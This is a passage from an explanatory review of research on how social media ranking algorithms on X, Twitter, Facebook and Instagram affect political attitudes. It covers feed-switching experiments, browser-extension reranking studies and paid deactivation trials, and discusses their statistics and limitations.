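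People then follow some of the accounts they discover. Among participants who began on the chronological feed, those randomly assigned to switch to the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists than those assigned to stay (0.18 SD, P = 0.010). They were no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

The follows then change what appears in the chronological feed. The extension saved both feeds whichever one a person was using, so the team could look at the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the algorithmic one. The share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, an increase of 60 percent. Before the experiment, the two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way. The interval around the 9-point difference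 is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and if they resembled the whole sample, about 145 of them had begun on the chronological feed.

Under this explanation, the algorithm's effects persist after people leave the algorithmic feed because they still follow the accounts it led them to. Participants who switched the algorithm off saw more posts from news outlets, both liberal and conservative, and fewer from liberal activists. The share of conservative posts in their feeds did not change significantly, and neither did the kinds of accounts they followed.

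In a platform's records, these new follows would count as the user's own choices. But similar people on the chronological feed followed conservative activists less often, so the algorithm caused the difference. This supports the objection that Chen and colleagues' data on YouTube subscriptions may hide the effect of earlier recommendations.

Users' tastes still determine which promoted accounts they follow. The algorithm raised the shares of posts from liberal and conservative activists by similar amounts (3.1 and 2.8 percentage points), but only conservative activists gained followers. Conservative posts rose from 5.4 to 9.3 percent of the political content that Democrats saw, and only from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents, yet the shift in opinions appears to come from Republicans and independents. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their sample is too small for reliable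 comparisons between subgroups. If the pattern is real, the algorithm mostly persuaded people who were already open to the message.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that the effects persist after the algorithm is switched off. No participant had the algorithm switched on and then off again during the experiment. The team measured the effect of switching it on while people were still using the algorithmic feed, and inferred persistence from different people, who were first exposed to the algorithm before the study began. Summaries often omit this inference. Nature Asia's summary describes effects that endure after the algorithm is gone, and Costa writes in a Bocconi University article, *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, that the influence persisted after the switch-off.

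The team had not expected the asymmetry, which the University of St.Gallen's statement on the study calls "very surprising at first." The statement attributes it to the continued follows, while the paper says only that they help explain it. A direct test would switch chronological users to the algorithmic feed for some weeks, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again later. It could also show whether opinions persist because of continued exposure or simply because people who have changed their minds about an issue don't change them back when the posts stop.

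### Did the two starting groups differ?

The asymmetry could also come from differences between people. Participants had chosen their starting feed, and people who left the default may respond to recommendations differently from people who never changed the setting. Random assignment makes each experiment valid on its own, but comparing the two experiments means comparing groups that selected themselves.

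Participants who began on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to have a college education (63 versus 56 percent), be white (82 versus 77 percent), and use X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the participants so that the two starting groups matched on such traits, and the results held. They also used those traits to predict who would begin on the chronological feed. If the traits caused the asymmetry, people who resembled chronological users should have reacted like them whichever feed they started on. The team found no significant pattern of that kind.

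Both checks cover only what the survey measured. Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that a trait such as a desire for control could influence both which feed people choose and how they react to new content.

The paper's claim about "initial" exposure also needs care. The algorithmic feed is the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used it before. If so, they had already been able to follow the accounts it promotes, yet switching it on again still changed their opinions. That might be because X's algorithm had changed, because they had left it quickly the first time, or because some of its effects do fade, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

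Compliance is a smaller worry. About 85 percent of participants said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time. Data from the extension showed that 89 percent of those who installed it were on the right feed, but people who agree to install tracking software are probably more cooperative than the rest. Unreported lapses would bias both estimates toward zero, so they matter most for the null result. If many people assigned to the chronological feed had gone back to the default, switching the algorithm off would appear to have no effect even if it had one.

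About 22 percent of those who completed the first survey did not complete the last one. Participants randomly switched to a different feed were slightly more likely to drop out than those who kept theirs (22.7 versus 20.9 percent). The team recalculated its results under extreme assumptions about who had dropped out and concluded that dropout does not explain the findings.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four outside academics praised the experiment's rigor but disagreed slightly about its meaning. Belén Laspra of the University of Oviedo considers the persistence hypothesis its most important contribution but warns that personality or stronger convictions could explain both users' choice of feed and their response. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome sees the conservative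 shift as a by-product of ranking for attention, since the posts that drew the most engagement in that setting happened to be conservative. The experiment can't settle whether he is right, because it compares X's algorithmic feed with a chronological one and not with a ranking that ignores engagement. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid points out that the study covers only people who already used X often, so it offers little evidence about newcomers.

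Studying new users would be the cleanest way to test for carry-over, since nothing has yet shaped whom they follow. The platform itself once ran a similar test.

### Users who never had the algorithm

When Twitter (now X) introduced its personalized home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users worldwide on the old chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared this holdout group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 percent of the other users. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter at the time.

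They measured the reach of a set of tweets, meaning the number of users who saw at least one of them, and defined amplification as

amplification = (share of the personalized group reached ÷ share of the holdout group reached) − 1

If tweets from a party reach 3 percent of the personalized group and 2 percent of the holdout group, their amplification is 50 percent. Huszár and colleagues calculated this for 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020.

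Personalization increased the reach of every major party, in some cases by more than 200 percent. In six of the seven countries, it favored the main party of the right over the main party of the left. The difference was largest in Canada (167 percent for the Conservatives and 43 percent for the Liberals) and also large in the United Kingdom (176 percent for the Conservatives and 112 percent for Labour). In Germany the difference was not significant. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate parties in the same country, which counts against the idea that the algorithm favored extreme parties.

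But for individual politicians, the team found no significant association between party and amplification. Both results can hold because a party's reach counts each user once. Suppose two parties each have two politicians. On the chronological timeline, each politician reaches 10 users, with no overlap, so each party reaches 20. Personalization doubles each politician's reach to 20. If the same 20 users see both of one party's politicians, that party still reaches 20 people and its amplification is zero. If the other party's two politicians reach different users, that party reaches 40 people and its amplification is 100 percent.

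The results for American news outlets depended on which organization had rated the outlets. Under AllSides ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right slightly more than the left. Under Ad Fontes Media ratings, it amplified the partisan left noticeably less than other groups, and most other differences were small.

The chronological users in Gauthier and colleagues' later experiment may have followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them in the past. The holdout group avoids this problem because its users had never had a personalized home timeline. The comparison therefore combines the ranking on a given day with differences in whom people followed that built up over about four years, and does not separate the two.

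The holdout group was still indirectly exposed to personalization, because its members saw posts that their friends had found through personalized feeds and retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make their figures too low. Twitter had also used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the algorithm under study depended partly on the experiment. The team measured reach but did not survey the groups. Surveys could have shown whether four years of personalization changed anyone's politics.

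*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) is a small audit from outside the company. The researchers created 20 automated accounts before the 2022 midterm elections, started each with one Senate candidate to follow, and let it add accounts from September to November. They then compared timelines with and without the algorithm for the 18 accounts with complete data. The algorithm moved the timeline slightly to the right for left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning accounts alike, but the political makeup of the followed accounts predicted the timeline's slant better than the algorithm did. This suggests that a modest change in whom people follow could matter more over time than the daily effect of ranking. The accounts never liked or reposted anything, so the audit did not capture personalization based on engagement.

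### What users say they want

In these studies, the chronological feed represents the user's own choices because it contains only accounts the user decided to follow. But following an account is an imprecise way to choose what to see. Someone might follow a journalist for the reporting but dislike the jokes, and an algorithm that removed the jokes would serve that person better than the chronological feed.

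*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, by Smitha Milli and colleagues, addresses this by asking users about individual posts. In February 2023, the team collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, answering questions that included whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one.

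The algorithm's picks were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than the chronological tweets (0.24 SD on both measures), and their authors sounded angrier (0.47 SD). Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall (0.06 SD), but for political tweets they preferred the chronological ones (0.18 SD). So the algorithm's political picks were not simply what people would have chosen on reflection, even though Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranking increased time spent on the site.

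Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger and partisan hostility than the algorithm's selection, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common. If users had deliberately chosen their tweets, their feeds would have been calmer and probably more one-sided, at least given a pool of only about 20 tweets per person.

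Participants also reported feeling worse about the opposing party (by 0.17 SD) moments after reading individual political tweets the algorithm had picked. Gauthier and colleagues found no such change when they asked about the parties in general after seven weeks. Both results could hold if the feeling fades quickly, but the studies also differed in their participants, questions and versions of the algorithm.

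Milli and colleagues acknowledge that carry-over through followed accounts also affects their chronological baseline. The same caution applies to a newer study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2024, 715 Americans ranked their values, such as tradition, caring or security, and a language model then labelled the values expressed in the posts available to them. The values in posts from followed accounts broadly matched the participants' own, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is an identical ranking and 0 is no relation. The values that the algorithm amplified correlated slightly negatively with the participants' own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

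Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain part of the gap. People tended to like and repost material that fitted their values, but they also replied to posts they disagreed with. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with hostile posts would receive more of them. The evidence is thin, since only 149 participants supplied usable records of likes, reposts and replies, and the team says the mechanism still needs a causal test.

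### Switching everyone at once

All of the attitude results on X come from changing the feeds of a few thousand people while millions of others kept theirs. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) simulate the effect of giving everyone a chronological feed. Their model first determines which posts from politicians and news outlets a user sees, then whether the user retweets them. They fitted it to Italian political debate on Twitter from 2018 to 2022.

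In the simulation, a chronological feed spread users' attention over more sources and reduced segregation, the tendency of sources to divide into clusters with separate audiences. Both effects appeared in every month, and retweets fell modestly. Two simulated measures aimed at users, warning them about manipulation techniques and prompting them to think about accuracy, left segregation essentially unchanged. Pisani and colleagues note that experiments on individuals would miss the fall in segregation under the chronological feed.

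The model reproduces monthly engagement fairly well (a correlation of 0.86 with the real data) and segregation less well (0.61). It takes the posts of politicians and outlets as given, so it can't show whether they would write differently for an audience using the chronological feed. Simulated users only retweet sources they retweeted the month before, so the model excludes the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose, in which the algorithm introduces people to unfamiliar accounts that they then keep following.

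## Re-ranking feeds with a browser extension

The X experiments compared the two feeds that the company offers. To test a feed that X does not offer, researchers can use a browser extension, a small program that people add to a browser such as Chrome. The extension can alter a page before it appears on the user's screen, as ad blockers do.

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how much hostile political material people saw on X. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

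### How the extension changes a feed

When someone opens the "For you" tab on X's website, X sends the browser about 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepts these posts before they appear and sends them to the researchers' server, where a small language model picks out the political ones. GPT-3.5, a larger model, then answers eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, including whether it expresses dislike of opposing partisans, support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post with at least four yes answers counts as hostile (the researchers' term is AAPA, for "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity"). The server returns the batch about three seconds after the user opened the page. The control group's posts go through the same steps, with the same delay, but come back in their original order.

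The team ran two experiments in parallel. In the first, which 727 people completed, the server pushed hostile posts down the treatment group's feeds, and posts with higher scores moved further. For example, a post in third place with a score of five moved down 150 places, although users could still reach it by scrolling. In the second, which 529 people completed, the treatment group saw more hostile posts. The researchers could not search all of X, so they took hostile posts that X had recommended in the previous 24 hours to other participants on the same political side and inserted them at random positions.

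Piccardi and colleagues recruited Americans from two survey panels between 7 July and 14 August 2024, during the presidential campaign. Participants had to identify as Democrats or Republicans, and at least 5 percent of the posts in their feeds had to be political, a rule that excluded about a quarter of the people screened. The team told them to use X every day, and only through the website. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days to get a baseline, then ran the altered feeds for seven days. During the baseline, 32 percent of the posts participants saw were political, and about a third of those were hostile.

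### What a week of fewer or more hostile posts did

The team asked participants how warmly they felt toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, both in a survey the day after the experiment and in short questions placed in the feed. The in-feed questions also covered emotions.

| Treatment group compared with its control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
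| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after (95% interval) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, in the feed (95% interval) | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, in the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The team estimates that a shift of about two points equals roughly three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. The intervals for the day-after results nearly reach zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. The team detected no effect on emotions in the day-after survey, and neither experiment significantly changed other attitudes, such as support for partisan violence, after the team adjusted for running many tests. Beckwith writes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter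 political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in warmth lasts.

The two experiments had similar effects on warmth even though they changed exposure by very different amounts. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. A 91 percent cut removes about 15 hostile posts a day, while a 23 percent increase adds about four. The added posts may have had more influence because the researchers drew them from the 100 highest-scoring candidates. The experiments may also have been too small to show a difference between the true effects.

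Participants are less likely to have given the answers they thought researchers wanted, because about 74 percent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the team had not made.

### One kind of content within the same feed

The experiment randomly chose which participants had hostile posts moved in their feeds, so self-selection cannot explain the difference between the groups. X still built both groups' feeds from their follows and earlier behavior. The experiment estimates the effect of demoting (or adding) hostile posts for a week among partisans who already saw political material on X's website.

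The experiment did not measure the effect of X's algorithm, which ran in both groups. Estimating that effect requires a comparison with a different system, such as the chronological timeline that Milli and colleagues used. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts drew more likes and reposts than nonpolitical ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Ranking by likes and reposts might therefore increase hostility mainly by promoting politics in general.

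Moving hostile posts down also moves other posts up, and X keeps learning from what people do with the altered feed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform that temporarily promoted clips of celebrities urging late-night users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and some of the extra engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender learning from users' responses that they liked celebrity videos. An extension could affect what X's recommender learns in the same way, and the measured effect would then include X's response to users' new behavior.

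Replacing the whole ranking, as Meta's 2020 experiments did, changes many kinds of content at once. Facebook's chronological feed, for example, contained less incivility but more politics. If less incivility makes people warmer toward the other party and more politics makes them colder, the two effects could cancel out.

The size of the change also matters. Facebook users in the like-minded experiment's control group saw 267 posts a day, and politics made up about 7 percent of the median user's feed, which suggests about 18 political posts a day. If a third of these were hostile, as on X, halving the hostile posts would remove three a day. On X, removing about 15 a day raised warmth by 2.1 points. If the effect is proportional to the number of posts, removing three would raise warmth by about 0.4 points, or 0.02 SD if ratings have an SD of 20. That is about the smallest effect on affective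 polarization that the like-minded experiment could reliably detect. This rough calculation spans two platforms and two elections, and the results for added posts suggest that the effect may not be proportional. But the calculation shows that a detectable effect on X is compatible with a null result on Facebook.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* (2025), outside experts disagreed about whether the new result contradicts Meta's. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo thought it appeared to. Walter Quattrociocchi argued that it helps to reconcile the evidence, because changing how much people see from each political side often does little, while reducing the animosity they see has a measurable effect. His reading fits the numbers better, although no experiment has tested both changes on the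 same users.

### Five alternative rankings on three platforms

A larger experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested whether such effects last longer than a week and occur on other platforms. It randomly assigned 9,386 Americans to their usual feeds or to one of five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, though some rankings started in October because of technical delays.

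- One ranking moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would find valuable.
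- The last added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Together, the rankings reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD. All five estimates were reductions, but only those for the ranking that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the ranking that added news (0.044 SD) were statistically significant on their own. Stray and colleagues preregistered the pooled analysis, which makes it more credible. However, they registered ten primary outcomes, and an effect that is significant only at the 5 percent level is weaker evidence when ten outcomes are tested.

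The gap between participants' warmth toward their own party and toward the other fell by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues call this similar to the 2.1 points in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, but that figure is the rise in warmth toward the other party alone. Some of the 1.5-point fall came from participants feeling cooler toward their own party, so their warmth toward the other party rose by less than 1.5 points.

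The team equates 1.5 points with about two and a half years of rising polarization. At the growth rate cited in Meta's advertising experiment, 0.021 SD a year, the 0.027 SD fall in the index would equal a little more than one year. By either estimate, months of treatment had a smaller effect than a week did on X. But the rankings differed, and the larger experiment did not require participants to have political feeds.

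The rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. Although polarization fell, participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts challenging stereotypes.

### When the feed changes what people write

Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because less polarized users might share calmer posts, but their experiment could not test this.

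In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. Jiménez-Durán's ProMarket article, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), reports that 742 people took part. The users whose feeds were filtered wrote less toxic content themselves, so the change would have reached other people's feeds as well. They also spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, which gives companies a reason not to hide such posts. In a separate survey experiment, the team found evidence that toxic content arouses curiosity.

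Piccardi and colleagues found no significant loss of engagement when they demoted hostile posts, but their data don't rule one out. The treatment group spent 42.2 minutes a day on X and the control group 46.8 minutes, a difference of about 10 percent that could be due to chance.

Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, cast doubt on how widely the effect on users' own writing applies. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports that, in trials with 200,000 users, filtering did not increase participation, reduce users' own offensive posts or bring people to the site more often. The platforms and filters differed, so filtering may work in some settings and not in others.

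### Who installs an extension

These extensions work in desktop browsers, but most people use social media on their phones. Piccardi and colleagues therefore asked participants to use only the website, which made the treatment stronger but their habits less typical. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a desktop, but participants' phones still showed the ordinary feed, so the experiment probably underestimates the effect of changing every feed.

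Volunteers who let researchers read and reorder their feeds may differ from other users. About two-thirds of the participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues were Democrats. In the larger experiment, 17,095 people installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey. Stray and colleagues found no sign that the kinds of people who dropped out differed between groups, which supports comparing the groups. But the results describe only the people who stayed, and people annoyed by slow or unfamiliar feeds were probably more likely to leave.

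Neither study measured attitudes long after the feeds returned to normal. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people one day later, and Stray and colleagues did their last survey in January 2025, while the alternative rankings were still in use. The larger experiment therefore found a small effect after three or four months of treatment, but did not test whether it would last once the treatment ended.

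### Working without the platform's consent

With a browser extension, researchers can design their own rankings and record what the control group sees, which the academics in Meta's project could not do. If a platform changes its algorithm during an experiment, as Meta did in 2020, the change should show up in those records. Stray and colleagues stored 196 million items that participants saw. Their experiment was independent of the platforms it studied but not of the industry, since Jigsaw, a unit of Google, helped fund it and supplied the classifiers for two of the rankings.

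Researchers can reorder only the posts that the platform sends to the browser, unless they collect others themselves, and they have to work out how the website communicates with its server. The guide *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains the steps for other teams, and the University of Washington's *Social media research tool can reduce polarization* (2025) reports that the team behind the X experiment has released its code.

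Companies can also object. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose extension collected the political advertisements that volunteers saw. Facebook argued that the project broke its terms of service.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to let eligible researchers access publicly available data, such as public posts. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access, including through terms of service that barred eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves.

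Researchers can also apply for non-public data through the national regulator, usually Ireland's for the large American platforms. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025 and give the results of companies' own tests of new features as an example of data researchers may request. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, so a study of American voters alone would be unlikely to qualify.

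European researchers could use Article 40 to request exposure records like those that Bakshy and colleagues analyzed at Facebook. But the article gives them no right to change anyone's feed, so they would still need a company's cooperation or willing volunteers to test a new ranking. Platform records could complement such an experiment, since they might show what participants saw on their phones, where the extension could not run.

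## Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

Researchers who cannot change a platform's feed can run a deactivation study, in which they pay randomly chosen people to stop using the platform. But people who leave Facebook lose both the ranking and the content it ranks, so these studies measure a broader effect than feed experiments do.

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues randomly assigned Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. They knew less about the news than the control group, their political views were less polarized, and they reported higher well-being. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and valued it less. A month away changed their preference,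 so the time people normally spend on Facebook is an imperfect measure of how much they want it.

### Six weeks off before the 2020 election

The project behind Meta's feed experiments ran a much larger version, which Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*. Meta placed invitations in the feeds of a random sample of American adults who had logged in during the previous month, but few of them ended up in the study.

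| Stage | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Received an invitation | 10.6 million | 2.6 million |
| Clicked on it | 673,388 | 319,271 |
| Agreed to take part and to leave for the payment | 52,821 | 51,955 |
| Entered the main analysis | 19,857 | 15,585 |

The last row contains people who completed the first survey, used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day, and gave answers that Meta could match to platform records. They were about one in 530 of those invited on Facebook and one in 170 of those invited on Instagram. The rate was similar in the 2018 experiment, where 2,897 of the 1.9 million people who saw its advertisements took part.

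The study offered a random 27 percent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before election day, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The long offer cost more, so putting fewer people in that group gave more precise estimates for the same budget. Because of the short offer, everyone left the platform for a while and knew the study was about leaving, so that knowledge should have affected both groups' answers in much the same way.

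Because the control group also took a week off, the experiment measures the effect of five further weeks away, from 30 September to 3 November. It cannot detect any effect of the first week that lasted until November, because both groups would show it.

Meta deactivated the accounts itself and recorded who logged back in, so the team did not have to rely on participants' reports. Messenger and WhatsApp kept working throughout.

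### From the offer to the effect of leaving

During the five weeks, about 90 percent of the one-week group used the platform on a typical day, compared with 15 to 20 percent of the six-week group. Some people in the six-week group never came back, others logged in now and then, and a few gave up on the bargain. A simple division into leavers and stayers would lose this detail, so Allcott and colleagues measured compliance on a sliding scale:

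D = (control group's average use − this person's use) ÷ control group's average use

Use is the share of the 35 days on which a person saw at least five pieces of content. D is the control group's average use minus the person's use, divided by the control average. If the control average is 0.9, someone who never logged in has D = 1, and someone who saw at least five pieces of content on 7 of the days has a use of 0.2 and D = 0.78. D is 0 for someone whose use equals the control average and −0.11 for someone who saw that much content every day.

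Comparing people with high and low values of D would bring selection bias back, so the team used an instrumental-variables estimate, which relies only on the part of D that the lottery (the "instrument") caused. The simplest form of the calculation has three steps.

1. Measure the intention-to-treat effect, which is how much the six-week offer changed the outcome.
2. Measure how much the offer changed D. If use fell from 0.9 to 0.15, the change is (0.9 − 0.15) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.83, a fall in use of about 83 percent.
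3. Divide the result of step 1 by the result of step 2.

The 0.83 is an approximation. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same experiment, gives the regression's values as 0.871 for Facebook and 0.893 for Instagram. For affective polarization on Facebook, the published estimate of −0.031 SD implies a raw difference between the groups of about −0.027 SD, because −0.027 ÷ 0.871 ≈ −0.031. In practice, the team ran one regression that also adjusted for people's earlier answers and demographic traits, which reduces noise from chance differences.

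The result is a local average treatment effect. It estimates the effect of never using the platform, compared with using it as often as the average control participant, on people who left because of the $150.

The sliding scale adds the assumption that every day given up has the same effect. If cutting down from daily use to one day a week already produces the full effect, dividing by 0.871 overstates the effect of quitting outright. The division makes each estimate only about 15 percent larger, so none of the main conclusions depends on it.

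### Knowledge, participation and votes

The table shows the estimated effects of leaving on the main political outcomes. Where it gives a range, the 95 percent confidence interval excludes larger effects.

| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 SD | −0.090 SD |
| Political knowledge (overall) | −0.033 SD, not significant | Near zero, not significant |
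| Affective polarization | −0.031 SD, not significant | −0.030 SD, not significant |
| Polarization on issues | Within ±0.04 SD | Within ±0.04 SD |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | Within ±0.04 SD | Within ±0.04 SD |
| Turnout | Within ±1.6 points | Within ±1.6 points |
| Net votes for Trump | −0.026, not significant | Not significant |

The team registered in advance that it would judge significance by Q-values, which correct for the number of tests. Eight main outcomes on two platforms make 16 tests. If the tests were independent and leaving had no effect, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 percent. If researchers accept every result with a Q-value of 0.05 or less, they should expect about 5 percent of those results to be false positives. The estimate for affective polarization on Facebook has a P value of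 0.049, which would pass an uncorrected test, but its Q-value is 0.189.

The small effect on overall knowledge combines two opposite effects. Leaving Facebook reduced news knowledge, the ability to tell real recent events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD. Fewer people who left knew, for example, that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court. For scale, college graduates in the control group scored 0.54 SD higher than other participants. Leaving also seems to have made people better at telling true claims from misinformation, such as the false claim that millions of fraudulent ballots were cast (0.042 SD), but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (Q = 0.132). Together, the results suggest that Facebook delivers both news and rumors, as did the experiment that removed reshared posts.

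The fall in participation is the largest effect in the table and the easiest to over-interpret. The measure counts six activities, and most of the change comes from two online ones, posting about politics and signing petitions. People who deactivated their Facebook accounts could not post there, so part of the effect follows directly from the treatment. The fall does not show that they cared less about politics, and they voted at about the same rate as everyone else.

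The effects on polarization were weaker in 2020 than in 2018. The 2018 experiment found a significant fall of 0.10 SD in issue polarization and a nonsignificant fall of 0.06 SD in affective polarization. Allcott and colleagues suggest that leaving Facebook makes less difference during a presidential campaign because people get so much political content elsewhere, or that the choice of issues mattered. They describe the 2020 effects on affective polarization as precise and close to zero, but the interval for Facebook runs from −0.062 SD to about zero. A fall of 0.062 SD would equal about three years of growth at the long-run rate of 0.021 SD a year. That would not be trivial for five weeks away, although the estimate itself is half that size.

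An average can also hide a shift in views toward one party. Leaving Facebook increased polarization on issues among strong Democrats and reduced it among strong Republicans, though the reduction was not significant. The team notes that this could happen if leaving moved both groups' views toward the Democrats, putting Democrats further from the other side and Republicans nearer to it. The two changes would largely cancel out in the average.

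The estimated effect on votes was in the same direction. The measure counts a vote for Trump as +1, a vote for Biden as −1 and anything else as 0, and leaving Facebook lowered it by 0.026 (interval −0.046 to −0.005). That change would result if 1.3 in every 100 participants switched from Trump to Biden, or if 2.6 in every 100 went from voting for Trump to not voting. The paper describes these as shares of Trump voters, but the arithmetic works only for shares of all participants. The estimate narrowly missed the registered significance threshold, with a Q-value of 0.076.

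Leaving Facebook could have changed votes, since about 20 percent of the control group reported voting differently from how they had said in September they would. But opinions of Trump hardly changed. Leaving lowered his favorability by 0.013 SD, and from the usual relationship between favorability and votes, the team would expect the vote measure to fall by about 0.008, less than a third of the estimated effect. The vote result is a good reason to run another experiment in a close election, but it is not strong enough to conclude that Facebook helped Trump.

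Differences in who answered the final survey, and when, could also distort the results. On Facebook, 91 percent of the six-week group and 89 percent of the one-week group completed it, and the six-week group tended to answer earlier. In the two weeks after the vote, Republicans' belief in the election's legitimacy fell sharply while Democrats' rose. Leaving the platforms appeared to raise that belief among Republicans, but the effect disappeared once the team adjusted for the date of each answer. The team also recalculated its results under worst-case assumptions about who had dropped out. The only main political effects that could still be distinguished from zero were the falls in participation among Facebook users and among Instagram users, and the fall in Trump votes among Facebook users.

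### Mood

Participants also reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Allcott and colleagues report that leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD (Q = 0.002). Leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD, which was not significant after correction (Q = 0.139). The Facebook effect would move someone at the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Across both platforms, the average change in the answers is equivalent to about 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

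That is about a fifth of the average effect of psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioral therapy in a review of 419 trials. It is also smaller than the 0.11 SD average that the team calculates for seven earlier experiments with breaks of at least a week. Those experiments had much smaller samples, and their confidence intervals were on average 4.6 times wider. *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes a review in *Scientific Reports* which concluded that giving up social media made people feel neither better nor worse. The effect seems to be small enough that whether reviewers find one depends on which trials they include.

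The payments make the mood result harder to interpret than the political results. The six-week group stood to earn $125 more than the control group, and the prospect of extra money might improve people's mood by itself. The difference is modest for six weeks, but the effect on mood is also modest.

The largest estimate was for women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, at 0.111 SD. The team had not planned this comparison in advance, and a test for differences among the four age and gender groups gave a P value of 0.062. The result fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but it needs a trial designed to test it.

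The researchers also used the same data to check how misleading self-selection can be. They estimated the effects as if there had been no lottery, first by comparing heavy and light users with similar characteristics, then by following the same people as their use changed. Both methods gave estimates that were off in unpredictable directions, sometimes with the wrong sign. Hundreds of published papers on social media and well-being rely on methods like these.

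### What people do instead

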